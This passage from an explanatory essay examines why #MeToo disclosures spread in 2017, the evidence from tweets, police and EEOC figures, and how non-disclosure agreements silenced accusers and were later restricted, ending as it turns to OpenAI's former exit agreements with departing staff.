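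The bigger difference between the Weinstein scandal and those around Cosby and Trump was in what followed. More than 85 women eventually accused Weinstein, according to Harvard Gazette's *Journalists Jodi Kantor and Megan Twohey* (2019). *The Effects of Social Movements* (Levy and Mattsson, 2024) cites the count of 200 men from *The New York Times*. It also reports that Google searches about sexual misconduct in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, rose by 85% on average in the year after #MeToo began. The Cosby and Trump scandals had brought no large and lasting rise, although both men were at least as prominent as Weinstein.

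Fowler's case most resembles that of an engineer at an AI company. She wrote that a manager at Uber had propositioned her on the company's chat system, and that human resources told her it was his first offence. She later met other women there who had reported the same man. Her post had large effects inside Uber and some in its industry, but it did not lead millions of people elsewhere to tell their own stories.

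### Why 2017 and not 2014 or 2016?

Many accounts of #MeToo begin with Ashley Judd. Three weeks after the first *Times* article, KQED's *Ashley Judd Says a Deal Helped Her Flee From Weinstein* (2017) called her account a key factor in Weinstein's downfall. In Tufts Now's *Journalist Jodi Kantor talks about the Hollywood exposé that led to sweeping* (2023), Kantor recalls telling Judd that no other major actress would go on the record: "I need to ask you to do it alone."

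But Kantor could also tell Judd that 25 years of evidence would support her account. The reporters had found records and traced the settlements that Weinstein and his company had paid. So Judd, who had left Weinstein's name out of her 2015 account, may not have had a threshold of zero. The documents made it more likely that people would believe her, which gave her some of the protection that other women's public accounts would have given.

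Fame alone cannot explain the wave, because some earlier accusers were also famous. Gretchen Carlson was a well-known television presenter, and Cosby's accusers included the models Beverly Johnson and Janice Dickinson. Susan Fowler was unknown, yet her blog post helped to bring down the head of one of the world's most valuable start-ups. Sunstein (2017) argued in a November newspaper column, *Weinstein, Trump and the end of self-silencing*, that people who set out to change a norm do better if they are famous, but that a large enough group can succeed without fame.

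Good documentation doesn't distinguish 2017 from the earlier cases either. In July 2015 a court released sworn testimony in which Cosby admitted obtaining sedatives to give to women he wanted to have sex with. Later that month *New York* magazine showed 35 of his accusers seated on its cover, with an empty chair for eleven others and for the women who had not come forward. The evidence against Cosby was as strong as the evidence against Weinstein, and more women had accused him publicly than accused Weinstein in the first *Times* article. Documents help explain why people believed Weinstein's accusers when they had not believed Ambra Battilana two years earlier, but not why people with no connection to Weinstein came forward too.

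The speed of Weinstein's fall is a more promising explanation. Within three days, everyone could see that accusing a powerful man might work. Cosby's accusers, by contrast, had waited years for consequences, and Trump's had seen him become president. Ailes fits this explanation poorly, because he lost his job in about two weeks without a similar wave of disclosures following. He reportedly left with some $40 million, which may have made his departure look less like a punishment, but that seems like an ad hoc defense of the theory.

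Jackson and colleagues give more weight to the women who had been telling such stories on Twitter for years before 2017. But the earlier hashtags did not grow steadily. #YesAllWomen drew a million tweets, while #SurvivorPrivilege drew more than 20,000 in a week in June 2014, #WhyIStayed more than 100,000 that September, and #TheEmptyChair more than 40,000 in July 2015. These later hashtags had narrower subjects, so their size is a crude test of whether earlier disclosures led to later ones. A better test would be whether people who had read or used the earlier hashtags were more likely to write "me too", but Jackson and colleagues don't offer that comparison.

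#TheEmptyChair does show one way in which a wave can start. The journalist Elon James White's first tweet of the magazine cover drew only a few hundred retweets. Then a rape survivor who could not speak openly sent him a private message, and he posted it without her name. Others replied with their own stories, so White offered to do the same for anyone who wrote to him, and the hashtag took off. Alyssa Milano's request in 2017 also made speaking easier, in a different way. #NotOkay had asked women to describe an assault, while Milano asked for two words. Many people also saw those words on Facebook, from friends, whereas the earlier hashtags had lived mainly on Twitter.

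All these explanations could easily be products of hindsight. With six cases and at least five possible causes, almost any explanation can be made to fit. If Ailes's resignation had set off a worldwide movement, commentators would now say that Carlson's fame, her lawsuit and his quick fall had made it inevitable. The causes may also have worked only in combination, and six cases are far too few to test that.

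Other countries offer a rough second test of whether early disclosures caused later ones. News about Weinstein reached South Korea in October 2017, but the movement there took off only in January 2018, after a prosecutor, Seo Ji-hyeon, described her assault on live television. Levy and Mattsson note that accusations against prominent local men set off the movement in many of the countries where it was strong. This fits the idea that people respond most to disclosures by people like themselves. The evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because nobody keeps track of the televised disclosures that no others followed.

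### What the tweets can show

Many disclosures can come at once without any of them causing the others. When it starts to rain, hundreds of people put up umbrellas within a minute because of the rain, not because they are copying each other. Weinstein's dismissal could have had a similar effect if it convinced many women separately that the time had come to speak. Showing that disclosures caused other disclosures requires evidence that people who saw more of them behaved differently from people who saw fewer.

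Gallagher and colleagues came closest to providing evidence that the early disclosures caused the later ones. They studied tweets from the first two weeks, separating disclosures of sexual violence from other tweets and detailed disclosures from those without details. Disclosures made up nearly half of the tweets that users wrote themselves and accounted for a disproportionate share of the interactions between users.

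Gallagher and colleagues estimated how many disclosures each person had seen by counting those posted earlier by the accounts that person followed. The more disclosures a person could have seen, the more likely they were to include details in their own. The researchers call these reciprocal disclosures and suggest that each one may have slightly reduced the stigma, making it easier for others to disclose.

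The finding fits a cascade but has other possible explanations. People who follow many survivors and activists may already be more comfortable giving details. Those who posted later had seen more disclosures, but they had also had more time to think about what to write. The measure of exposure is also rough, because somebody who follows an account may never see a given tweet, and the follower data were incomplete for 41% of the people who disclosed.

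A more basic problem is that everyone in the data had spoken. The study can show that some speakers said more than others, but not what led a silent person to speak. Suppose 250 women disclosed, of whom 50 had seen few earlier disclosures and 200 had seen many. If 1,000 women with something to disclose had seen few and another 1,000 had seen many, then 5% of the first group spoke and 20% of the second, and it would be right to conclude that seeing disclosures encouraged women to speak. But if 4,000 had seen many, then 5% of each group spoke and exposure made no difference. The 250 tweets would look the same in both cases, so a researcher would need to know about the women who wrote nothing to tell the cases apart.

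Albrecht's *#MeToo Anti-Network*, a project at Harvard's metaLAB, gives a very different picture of the hashtag. Albrecht's team took a random sample of a million #MeToo tweets and read all 894 that had more than 100 retweets. Only eight were personal stories. (Elsewhere the project gives the figures as nine out of 892.) The rest were mostly news and political argument, some of it trolling, and many tweets clearly came from bots.

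The figures of less than 1% and nearly half can both be right. The 894 tweets came from Albrecht's sample of one million, so they provide almost no evidence about what the rest contained. The periods also differ, since Gallagher's tweets come from the first fortnight, when people were answering Milano. Albrecht's run from 2017 to 2020, during which the hashtag became a political weapon in the United States, notably in the fight over Brett Kavanaugh's appointment to the Supreme Court.

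Personal accounts were common among tweets that got little attention. Albrecht's team also examined 3,930 tweets in the sample that used #WhyIDidntReport and selected more than 1,000 of them as testimony. Other users had almost never retweeted these. In *The Silence Breakers*, Gjika and Stubbs-Richardson searched for personal stories among tweets from the first fortnight that nobody had retweeted, and found enough to study why survivors had chosen to speak.

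The share of disclosures also depends on what researchers count as one. *#MeToo on Campus* (Duong, Pham and colleagues, 2020) cites another sample of tweets in which 11% disclosed personal experiences. That is far below half, probably because some researchers count a bare "me too" as a disclosure while others require a description of the experience.

Duong and colleagues studied about 51,000 #MeToo users who followed the Twitter accounts of 200 American universities. Universities with more officially reported rapes per student in 2015 also had more #MeToo users per student. If people had used the hashtag only because it was fashionable, there would be little reason for the two rates to be related. But students at some universities may simply have been more willing to speak, both to officials in 2015 and on Twitter two years later.

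In the Twitter studies, celebrities, newspapers and politicians got most of the attention and made the hashtag widely known, while the disclosures themselves mostly reached small audiences of friends and followers. This suggests that the wave did not spread through a few moving stories that everyone read. The pattern would fit Granovetter's point that people give more weight to their friends than to strangers, but nobody has measured that effect directly for #MeToo.

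### Did more people go to the police?

Reporting a crime is much harder than posting "me too" online, since it can mean repeated interviews, lost income and retaliation. A change in how many people reported crimes would therefore show that #MeToo affected more than what people posted. Levy and Mattsson tested for such a change using police records from 31 OECD countries, which together hold 88% of the OECD's population.

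A simple comparison of reports before and after October 2017 would be misleading, since crime reports change for many reasons. So they made three comparisons at once. They compared the period before the movement with its first six months, sex crimes with other crimes, and countries where Google searches for #MeToo were above the OECD median in October 2017 with countries where they were below it. The effect is then

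(change in sex crimes − change in other crimes, strong-movement countries) − (the same difference, weak-movement countries).

Reports of sex crimes rose by about 13% relative to reports of other crimes in countries with strong #MeToo movements, and by about 2% in countries with weak ones. The difference, a little over 10%, is the estimated effect of #MeToo. Another cause could explain this difference only if it began in late 2017, affected sex crimes more than other crimes, and did so mainly in the countries where people were searching for #MeToo.

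If the movement had had no effect, chance alone would produce an estimate this far from zero about 6% of the time, which just misses the usual 5% standard. The estimate becomes more precise when larger countries count for more, and the estimated effect stays between 8% and 14% when any single country is dropped. Levy and Mattsson also considered whether a rise in reported crimes had instead made people search for #MeToo. To test this, they predicted where the movement would be strong from the share of people who speak English, which a jump in crime reports cannot change, and got a similar estimate.

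In countries with strong movements, the effect stayed between 9% and 13% until the data ended, 15 months after the movement began. In the United States it was still about 8% after two years, although public interest had faded by then. The 2025 version of the paper relies mainly on the simpler comparison between sex crimes and other crimes, and again finds an effect of about 10%. Levy and Mattsson estimate that the movement led to 26,371 additional reports in its first six months in the 16 strong-movement countries for which they had data.

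Several findings suggest that the rise in reports wasn't caused by a rise in crime. In eight American cities, reports made more than a month after the crime rose by 19%, compared with 7% for those made sooner. Reports of crimes committed before October 2017 also rose, and the movement can't have caused those crimes. The economist Germain Gauthier also compared delayed and prompt reports, in New York, Los Angeles, Seattle and Cincinnati. According to Bocconi University, delayed reports in those cities more than doubled between 2010 and 2020, with a particularly large rise after #MeToo, while prompt reports rose far less. If the number of crimes had stayed the same, both should have risen by similar amounts, so Gauthier concludes that sex crimes became rarer as victims became more willing to report them.

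In American data, reports of sexual assault that led to an arrest rose by 4%, while those that led to no arrest rose by 10%. Part of the gap is probably because old cases are harder to prove.

Levy and Mattsson also examined why more people reported, and their findings count against the idea of safety in numbers. They used surveys of students at 21 American universities from 2015 and 2019. Students were no more likely in 2019 to think that officials would take a report seriously, and women were less likely to think so. Students who had not reported an assault were no less likely to give shame or fear of not being believed as a reason. The share who said the assault had not been serious enough to report fell by 13 percentage points, the biggest change of any reason.

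In a separate poll from October 2018, 24% of employed Americans agreed that #MeToo had made them realise they might have been victims of sexual harassment at work. So the evidence favours the mechanism Sunstein emphasised, in which other people's accounts change how someone judges their own past. It gives less support to Gallagher and colleagues' suggestion that disclosures reduced stigma.

I would give the surveys some weight, but not much. The 2015 and 2019 questionnaires offered slightly different answer options, and students were describing reports to their university, not to the police. Someone who thinks less of women who complain may still believe that everyone else has become more sympathetic, and the surveys didn't ask about that. A report to the police about an unknown man also differs from a public accusation against Weinstein, where the number of other accusers mattered a great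 deal.

The study also can't isolate the effect of the hashtag, or of any other part of the movement, because it measures the combined effect of everything that happened that autumn, including the newspaper investigations, the dismissals and the posts by friends. It is still good evidence that a wave of public disclosure led other people to make difficult private disclosures.

Survey evidence is less encouraging. *#MeToo and Sexual Violence Reporting in the National Crime Victimization Survey* (Worthen and Schleifer, 2024) compared what Americans told government interviewers before and after the movement began. Reports of sexual violence rose at first, mainly among White women, but the rise had disappeared by the last period studied. These results differ from the police data on how long the change lasted and whom it reached, but they don't necessarily contradict them, because police records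 and interviews measure different things.

### Complaints at work

Complaints to the EEOC rose by a similar proportion. The 2018 federal fiscal year began on 1 October 2017, four days before the *Times* article, so the annual figures almost exactly separate complaints made before the article from those made after it. The table combines figures from the EEOC's *Sexual Harassment in Our Nation's Workplaces* with later ones from the law firm Littler.

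| Fiscal year | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual harassment charges | 6,758 | 6,696 | 7,609 | 7,514 | 6,587 | 5,581 | 6,201 | 7,732 |

The number of sexual harassment charges filed with the U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had been falling slowly for several years before it rose by 13.6% in 2018. It then fell below its 2017 level, probably in part because the pandemic emptied many workplaces, and by 2023 it had passed the 2018 peak. These figures have no comparison group, so they can't show how much of the 2018 rise #MeToo caused. Even if #MeToo caused the whole rise, the increase was about 900 formal charges in a year, while millions of people had joined the conversation on Facebook in a single day.

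Retaliation did not become much less common among those who complained. About 44% of the sexual harassment charges in 2018 came with a charge of retaliation, and about 41% did in 2021. (These are the agency's own counts, and they are well below the figure of more than 70% that Bullock gives for harassment claims.)

### Who stayed silent

Most people who had something to report still did not report it. In the student surveys, the share of assaults that victims reported to a university programme rose by five percentage points from roughly one in eight, a large relative increase that still left more than four out of five unreported. Some of Weinstein's accusers also waited. Rowena Chiu, a former assistant, did not publicly accuse him of trying to rape her until September 2019 (Los Angeles Times, 2019), and she broke a non-disclosure agreement to do it.

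In police data, Levy and Mattsson found almost the same increase for Black and White victims, and no large differences between richer and poorer counties. These findings don't support the criticism, made from the start, that the movement served famous White women and passed over the low-paid. In a 2018 poll, Black and Hispanic women were more likely than White women to feel that #MeToo represented them.

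But a county's average income doesn't show whether a hotel cleaner reported her supervisor. A low-paid worker who loses her job may be unable to pay the rent, and newspapers are unlikely to spend months investigating her manager. In November 2017 an organisation of women farm workers published an open letter of support to the women of Hollywood. Writing on behalf of about 700,000 labourers, they said that they too had been harassed by men who could hire and fire them. They named no employers. Speaking as a group let them describe the problem without exposing any one worker, but it also left the men responsible in their jobs.

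### Backlash and lawsuits

Opinion of women who complained did not improve, though it did not clearly worsen either. Between 2016 and the winter of 2018–19, Americans became less likely to say that sexual harassment at work was no longer a problem, but no less likely to agree that women who complain about harassment "often cause more problems than they solve." The response also differed by party. Reports to the police rose less in counties that had voted heavily for Trump, and on balance women who had voted for him felt that the movement did not represent them.

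Some of the accused sued. In France, the journalist Sandra Muller started the hashtag #BalanceTonPorc, which urged women to name the men who had harassed them. She named Éric Brion, a television executive. Brion apologised for his remarks to her but denied harassment and sued for defamation. A Paris court ordered Muller to pay €15,000 in damages in 2019, but an appeal court overturned the judgment in 2021.

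The actor Johnny Depp sued over two publications about the same marriage and got opposite results. In 2020 a judge in London rejected his claim against *The Sun*, which had called him a wife beater, and found the article substantially true. In 2022 a jury in Virginia decided that his former wife, Amber Heard, had defamed him in a newspaper essay that did not mention his name, and awarded him $15 million, which the judge reduced to about $10 million. The jury also awarded Heard $2 million on her counterclaim.

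A few famous cases can affect other people's decisions, even though they cannot show how often accusers are sued. Millions followed the Virginia trial, and anyone thinking of naming a man could picture herself in Heard's place. Winning can also take years. Muller was a defendant for more than three years before the appeal court ruled in her favour.

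## What part did non-disclosure agreements play, and what changed when laws limited them?

Amber Heard and Sandra Muller could at least try to defend themselves in court by showing that what they had written was true. Most of the women who had settled with Weinstein did not have that defence, because they had signed contracts promising not to disclose what had happened, and even a true statement would breach those contracts.

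### What people sign, and when

People sign non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) in very different circumstances, and many sign one when they start a job. A hiring NDA is meant to protect trade secrets and client data, but its wording is often broad enough to cover much else. Fortune (2019) reported that Google, Apple and Amazon expected every employee and contractor, however junior, to sign one, and asked the same of visitors. Anyone who talked too much about pay or a manager's odd behaviour risked a lawsuit.

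In a settlement NDA, one side pays to end a dispute and the other agrees to keep quiet. According to *Shedding Light on Secret Settlements* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2025), nearly all such agreements in the United States keep the sum secret, and many also forbid the claimant to discuss what happened. They often set the damages for a breach in advance, at $750,000 for each violation in one case.

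A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, including criticism based on facts that are already public. It can appear in a hiring contract, a settlement or the papers an employee signs when leaving.

Settlement NDAs may help explain why two of the earlier cases did not grow into something like #MeToo. Ambra Battilana signed one for $1 million in April 2015, weeks after she had gone to the police about Weinstein. She later said her English had been too poor to understand the eighteen-page document. She had to hand over her phone and her email passwords. She also signed a statement withdrawing her accusation, which Weinstein's side could release if she broke the agreement. The agreement prevented the woman who had accused him most publicly from adding to her story or answering the newspapers.

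Gretchen Carlson reportedly settled with Fox News for about $20 million in September 2016, two months after she sued Roger Ailes. According to Bullock and Hersch's *The Impact of Banning Confidential Settlements on Discrimination Dispute Resolution* (2024), her agreement prevented her from discussing her allegations. That silenced Ailes's best-known accuser, but about 20 other women had also accused him by then.

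### The agreement that Perkins and Chiu signed

In 1998 Zelda Perkins was Weinstein's assistant in London. While they were at the Venice Film Festival, a new colleague, Rowena Chiu, told Perkins that Weinstein had tried to rape her. Weinstein has denied any non-consensual sex. Perkins described what happened next to a committee of British MPs in 2018, without naming Chiu, in *Written submission from Zelda Perkins (SHW0052)*.

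Perkins confronted Weinstein and reported him to her superior, and she and Chiu both resigned. They wanted him prosecuted, but their lawyers said they had no realistic chance because the incident had happened in Italy, there was no physical evidence and Weinstein was far richer than they were. When Perkins suggested telling Disney, which owned Weinstein's company, Miramax, the lawyers warned that the two companies could ruin the women and their families. The only option left was a claim for money.

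The women's lawyers thought each could ask for a year's salary, which was about £20,000 for Perkins and £16,000 for Chiu. Perkins insisted on £250,000 between them, and Weinstein's side accepted within 48 hours. The other terms took much longer to negotiate. One session lasted from five in the afternoon until five the next morning. Weinstein's lawyers wanted the names of everyone Perkins had told. She refused, and the final agreement described these people without naming them.

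The agreement forbade the two women to discuss the events with friends, family or each other. Before speaking to a therapist, an accountant or a new lawyer, they had to get that person to sign an NDA too. Neither woman could keep a copy of the contract.

In *Professional Ethics and NDAs*, the law professor Richard Moorhead quotes a clause that allowed Perkins to give evidence only if the law required it. She had to give Weinstein's lawyers 48 hours' notice (in a criminal case, "where reasonably practicable") and then disclose as little as possible. Moorhead points out that the police rely mostly on witnesses who choose to talk and cannot normally force anyone to. If a detective had asked about another woman's complaint, Perkins would have had to break the contract to help. Moorhead argues that such a clause might amount to perverting the course of justice, though he does not claim that anyone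 committed that crime.

Perkins had also negotiated terms that required Weinstein to see a therapist for three years and Miramax to appoint three people to handle complaints. If Weinstein settled another claim within two years, Miramax had to either dismiss him or tell Disney about that claim and the 1998 agreement. That last term would have connected a second woman's complaint to Chiu's. Perkins says that Weinstein and Miramax ignored the terms. She had the right to check compliance for three years but gave up after about one.

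The two women did not speak to each other again until late 2017. Perkins looked for other work in film, but interviewers hinted that she had been having an affair with Weinstein, and the contract stopped her from telling them why she had left. She moved abroad for five years. Chiu twice tried to kill herself, according to Index on Censorship's *End for the NDAs which protected Harvey Weinstein* (2026).

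Perkins broke the agreement in October 2017 by telling her story to the *Financial Times*. BBC's *Harvey Weinstein* reported that she had received £125,000 for her silence. When she then looked for a lawyer, the large, reputable firms she approached all turned her down. She suspected that they could not be seen to advise her because they wrote similar agreements for their own clients. She eventually found a solicitor and a senior barrister through a personal introduction.

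In March 2018 she gave evidence to MPs in person, followed by Mark Mansell, whose firm had acted for Weinstein and Miramax. In the Women and Equalities Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018), he said he had followed his professional duties at the time, but would now make it clearer that such a contract did not restrict anyone from taking part in a criminal case. He also said people were very rarely refused a copy of their own agreement.

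Perkins had not been ready to speak alone, and by the time she spoke, Ashley Judd and many others had accused Weinstein. Chiu was bound by the same agreement and waited almost two years after Perkins broke it. Both women eventually spoke despite the agreement, but it may have raised the number of others who had to speak first.

### How one agreement can silence ten women

Suppose that, in the earlier example of ten women with thresholds from 0 to 9, the producer pays the woman with threshold 0 to sign an NDA. Nobody else is willing to go first, so the other nine stay silent too, even though they haven't signed or received anything.

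If he settles with the woman whose threshold is 5 instead, the five women with lower thresholds still speak. The woman with threshold 6 needs six others to speak first, so the cascade stops there. In general, binding the woman with threshold k leaves k women speaking. If the producer picked one of the ten at random, he would silence 5.5 women on average, including the one he paid.

He is unlikely to pick at random, however, because men usually pay women who complain, and a woman who complains before anyone else has probably has a low threshold for speaking out. Perkins confronted Weinstein, told her superior and wanted to go to the police and Disney. She might have started a cascade in 1998, but the agreement kept her quiet for 19 years.

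A group of ten women with evenly spaced thresholds is unusually easy to silence. In a larger group, several women may be willing to speak first, and the producer would need to find and pay all of them. Settlements also leave records. Weinstein's agreements probably delayed the disclosures for many years, but the payments that Kantor and Twohey traced became part of the evidence against him.

An NDA also affects women who have not yet met the producer. Each new victim may think she is the only one, because the women who could tell her otherwise have promised not to. In Lee and Suen's model, believing that there are other victims leads women to report early, and a secret settlement weakens that belief.

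Secrecy also makes it harder for a later victim to convince others. If the first woman has signed an NDA, the sceptical listener in the earlier calculation hears the second woman's report as though it were the first, and puts the chance of guilt at 56% instead of 86%. The same can happen to a third and fourth woman if each signs an NDA before the next one complains.

### Why a doubtful clause still deters people

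Perkins told the MPs she had thought she would probably go to jail if she broke the agreement. She was wrong, because breaking an NDA can lead to a civil claim for damages but not a criminal charge, as The Express Tribune explains. Perkins said nobody had told her the agreement might be unenforceable. She had no copy to show another lawyer, and any lawyer she consulted would first have had to sign an NDA.

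A better-informed person might still keep quiet. In the earlier table of invented values, the retired actress spoke first because she expected a benefit of 1 and harm of 0.6. Suppose she has signed an NDA that a court would probably refuse to enforce, but she thinks there's a 5% chance that the producer will sue her anyway. Even if she won, the legal fees and years of worry would do her 20 units of harm. A 5% chance of that adds 1 to her expected harm, which rises to 1.6, so she no longer speaks first.

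She would still speak second, because once another woman has spoken, her expected benefit is 3 and her expected cost, including the lawsuit, is 1.5. The NDA has only raised her threshold from 0 to 1. But the established actress and the assistant were relying on someone else to speak first, so even a weak clause can keep all three women silent.

Employers have little to lose by including an NDA clause even when it would be void. Engstrom and colleagues interviewed lawyers in California after the state had banned many settlement NDAs, and found signs in seven of the interviews that some parties were still using them. One lawyer who represented employees said that a client could "just sign the thing" because it would be void anyway. That may be sound legal advice, but years later the client may remember signing the clause better than she remembers being told it was void.

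### The case for confidentiality

Some women want secrecy as much as the men they accuse do. The lawyer Gloria Allred, who has represented many harassment victims, says they often don't want their families, colleagues or future employers to know what happened. A woman who settles privately gets some compensation without a trial or the kind of newspaper coverage that Battilana received.

An accuser can also sell her silence. Perkins and Chiu received almost seven times their combined annual salaries, although their lawyers had expected one year's pay. Some of that money may reflect the strength of their claims rather than the value of their silence, but Perkins recalled that Weinstein's lawyers had fought over the conditions, not the sum. If the law had stopped the women from selling their silence, he might have offered much less, or nothing. The American lawyers Debra Katz and Lisa Banks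 warn that a ban would often leave victims to choose between suing in public and saying nothing.

The argument against allowing these deals is that much of the harm falls on people outside them. The woman and the producer may both prefer a private settlement to a trial, but the next assistant he hires has no say in the agreement and may be harmed because of it. But Bullock and Hersch point out that an employer that has to pay for each complaint has a reason to prevent the next one, even if the payments are secret. If a ban leads to fewer settlements and victims do not go public instead, employers may have less reason to stop harassment than before.

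For decades both sides argued about this with almost no data. Engstrom and colleagues could test some of the predictions because California's ban on many settlement NDAs took effect in January 2019. They analysed more than 250,000 cases from the Los Angeles County Superior Court and compared cases covered by the law with other employment cases.

- Before the law, people filed about 90 covered cases a month. Filings fell by 8% or 12% afterwards, depending on the comparison group, and only the larger estimate was statistically significant, at a lenient standard.
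- The share of cases that lasted at least 18 months had been 40%. It rose by between one and five percentage points.
- Activity within each case, measured by entries on the court's docket, fell by about 4%, which could easily be chance.

Engstrom and colleagues had no data on the sums paid, so they asked lawyers whether the law had weakened claimants' bargaining power. Of the fifteen who gave a clear answer, only one thought it had, in perhaps 10% of cases. Several lawyers said the law had brought their clients great relief, because they no longer had to fear breaking an NDA.

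These results count against the predictions of disaster, but they don't show that secrecy is worthless to victims. The covered cases were already changing differently from the others before the law took effect, which makes the findings on length and activity hard to interpret. The lawyers relied mainly on memory. The study can't show what happened to women who settled before filing anything, and the 2019 law still allowed them to sign NDAs. Those who cared most about privacy may have been in that group.

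Bullock and Hersch compared states with and without bans and found more discrimination claims in federal courts after a ban. Settlements became slightly less common in both federal court and private arbitration. Some people in Los Angeles may have moved their claims from state to federal court, which could explain why the results there seem inconsistent with these findings. Engstrom and colleagues considered that possibility, though none of the lawyers they interviewed mentioned it.

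Laws that limit NDAs may also harm women who have no complaint. *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market* (Chen, Ma and Zhang, 2026) found that start-ups hired fewer women after states weakened NDAs, apparently because employers saw a greater legal risk. The same start-ups promoted more women, and more of their male managers left.

### What the new laws cover

The table sets out the main American laws that limit NDAs and the British one, which is not yet in force.

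| Law | In force | Agreements covered | Subjects covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 820, the STAND Act | 2019 | Settlements reached after the claimant has filed a lawsuit or an official complaint | Sexual assault, sexual harassment and sex discrimination |
| California's SB 331, the Silenced No More Act | 2022 | The same settlements, and many agreements with departing staff | Adds harassment and discrimination based on race, religion, age, disability and other characteristics |
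| US Speak Out Act | 2022 | Agreements made before a dispute arises | Sexual harassment and sexual assault |
| UK Employment Rights Act 2025, section 24 | Planned for January 2027 | Any agreement between an employer and a worker, with exceptions | Harassment and discrimination, and how the employer responded |

SB 820 lets the parties keep the sum secret and lets the claimant hide her own identity. As CalMatters' *Secret Settlements* explains, it does not let them hide the name of the accused. Engstrom and colleagues think these compromises are the most likely reason so little changed in the courts. SB 820 alone would not have helped Perkins or Chiu, who settled before filing anything. An employer could avoid the law by paying before a claim reached the court. SB 331 later narrowed this gap for employees who sign an agreement as they leave.

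The Speak Out Act has almost the opposite gap. It frees an employee from a promise of silence she made on her first day, before she knew what she might need to disclose, but not from one she makes later in return for money. Carlson campaigned for the law, yet it does not cover settlements like hers. Weinstein could have used the same agreements if the Act had been in force.

Other states did not go as far as California. Stanford Law School's *Secret Settlement Reform* (2026) counts at least sixteen states with some limit on secret settlements and calls several of the laws almost useless. New York, for example, allows confidentiality if the person complaining prefers it, but an employer can make stating that preference a condition of payment. The laws in Arizona, Louisiana and Tennessee apply only when the government is a party.

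The British law grew out of a campaign that Perkins led after she broke her agreement. In March 2025 the government told her that its employment bill would not include a ban on such NDAs. The MP Louise Haigh then proposed one with support from several parties, and the government wrote its own version. The bill became law on 18 December 2025. According to the UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), the law will void any term that stops a worker from speaking about harassment or discrimination, including a non-disparagement clause.

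The ban had still not taken effect in early December 2026. *Prime Minister calls time on abusers hiding in plain sight* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced strict limits on when employers may use NDAs on 24 November, and *Young women should not meet adults alone at work, says Phillipson* (Jones, 2026) reported that the changes would take effect in January. The law will not apply to agreements already signed, so it will not release anyone in the position Perkins and Chiu were in.

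It also leaves out many self-employed people. An actress who meets a producer to discuss a part is not yet working for him, and many of Weinstein's accusers were in that position. The MP Layla Moran raised the subject in parliament a week before the announcement. Moran (2026), in *NDAs must never be used to silence victims*, wrote that the prime minister had promised plans to protect freelancers next year.

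The law's effect will depend on its exceptions. The government wants workers to be able to choose confidentiality, and in April 2026 it proposed conditions for a valid NDA. One of them, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson, was written advice from an independent lawyer. Perkins and Chiu had their own lawyers in 1998, who told them they had no better option. Independent advice would have helped Perkins understand that she could not go to jail, but it would not have made her case against Weinstein any stronger. If the final rules depend mainly on what the worker says she wants, they could have the same weakness as New York's law.

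### Ifeoma Ozoma and the technology industry

Ifeoma Ozoma worked on public policy at Pinterest. In June 2020, after leaving, she and her former colleague Aerica Shimizu Banks publicly accused the company of paying them unfairly and retaliating when they complained. Both women are Black, and their complaints concerned race as well as sex. Pinterest said it had investigated and had treated them fairly. Ozoma broke an NDA by speaking publicly.

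California's 2018 law, SB 820, covered sex discrimination but not race discrimination, so it protected only part of what the women had to say. Ozoma worked with the law's author, state senator Connie Leyva, on a bill to close the gap, and the governor signed it as the Silenced No More Act in October 2021. Beam reported in *New California law limits some workplace secret settlements* that the accusations against Pinterest had partly inspired the act.

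The same month, Ozoma launched *The Tech Worker Handbook*, a free online guide to the law, the press and personal security for tech workers who are thinking of speaking out. She also worked with investors who pressed large technology companies to give staff in other states the same freedom to speak. Her campaign was about unlawful treatment at work, so an engineer who thinks a legal AI system is dangerous would get little help from the law she won, whatever the terms of an AI company's exit agreement.

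### What workers said after states narrowed NDAs

Beginning in 2019, California, New Jersey and Illinois passed laws that stopped employers from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct. Most research on these laws looks at lawsuits. In *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2026) instead studied what workers told one another, using millions of reviews from Glassdoor, a website where current and former employees rate their employers, often anonymously.

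Reviews could have become more critical for many reasons, especially so soon after #MeToo, so the researchers compared industries where NDAs are common with industries where they are rarer. If workers everywhere had simply become more willing to complain, negative information should have increased by about the same amount in both. It increased more where NDAs were more common, which suggests that fear of breaking them had kept some people quiet.

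The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) gives the main results:

| Measure | Change after the laws |
| --- | --- |
| Mentions of harassment | up 24% |
| Average rating of employers | down about 6% |
| Length of the section on an employer's faults | up about 8% |
| Length of the section on its strengths | no change |
| Advice to management | up 6% |

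Ratings fell mainly for employers that already had low ones, so the gap between good and bad employers widened. This would be expected if NDAs had been hiding real problems. If reviewers had just become gloomier, ratings should have fallen for good employers too. Reviewers also became more likely to give details about themselves, such as their job. Readers find reviews with these details more believable, and people who fear retaliation are less likely to include them.

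Even after a 24% rise, mentions of harassment could still be uncommon. If one review in a hundred had mentioned it before, the new figure would be about one in eighty. The laws also strengthened protection against retaliation, as Sockin and colleagues noted in an earlier working paper, so we can't tell from the study how much of the change came from that protection and how much from the limits on NDAs.

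Writing a review on Glassdoor is also far safer than accusing a powerful man by name. Few reviewers are likely to have settled a claim, so the results probably reflect NDAs signed at hiring more than agreements like the one Perkins signed. They still show that fear of a lawsuit can suppress even criticism that is easy to post and mostly anonymous. The study did not test whether one reviewer's complaint encouraged the next, as it would in a disclosure cascade.

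Workers also seem to have complained more to officials. The 2022 draft by Sockin, Sojourner and Starr found a rise in work-related complaints to federal agencies after the laws. Cheng and others (2025), as described in *Building Human Capital*, found a substantial increase in inspections prompted by whistleblower reports to the federal workplace safety agency. *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, an early draft by deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026), reports that workplaces became safer and employers filled vacancies faster after the laws.

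## What stops AI company staff from voicing safety worries?

Harvey Weinstein bought women's silence with settlements, which gave them money they would not otherwise have had. Until May 2024, OpenAI used a cheaper method. It asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and its paperwork said they could lose pay they had already earned if they refused.

Much of that pay was equity, a stake in the company that grows in value as the company does. Equity usually vests over several years, so employees gain the right to it in stages as they work. They normally keep vested equity when they leave. A Californian employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

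### How OpenAI's exit agreement became public

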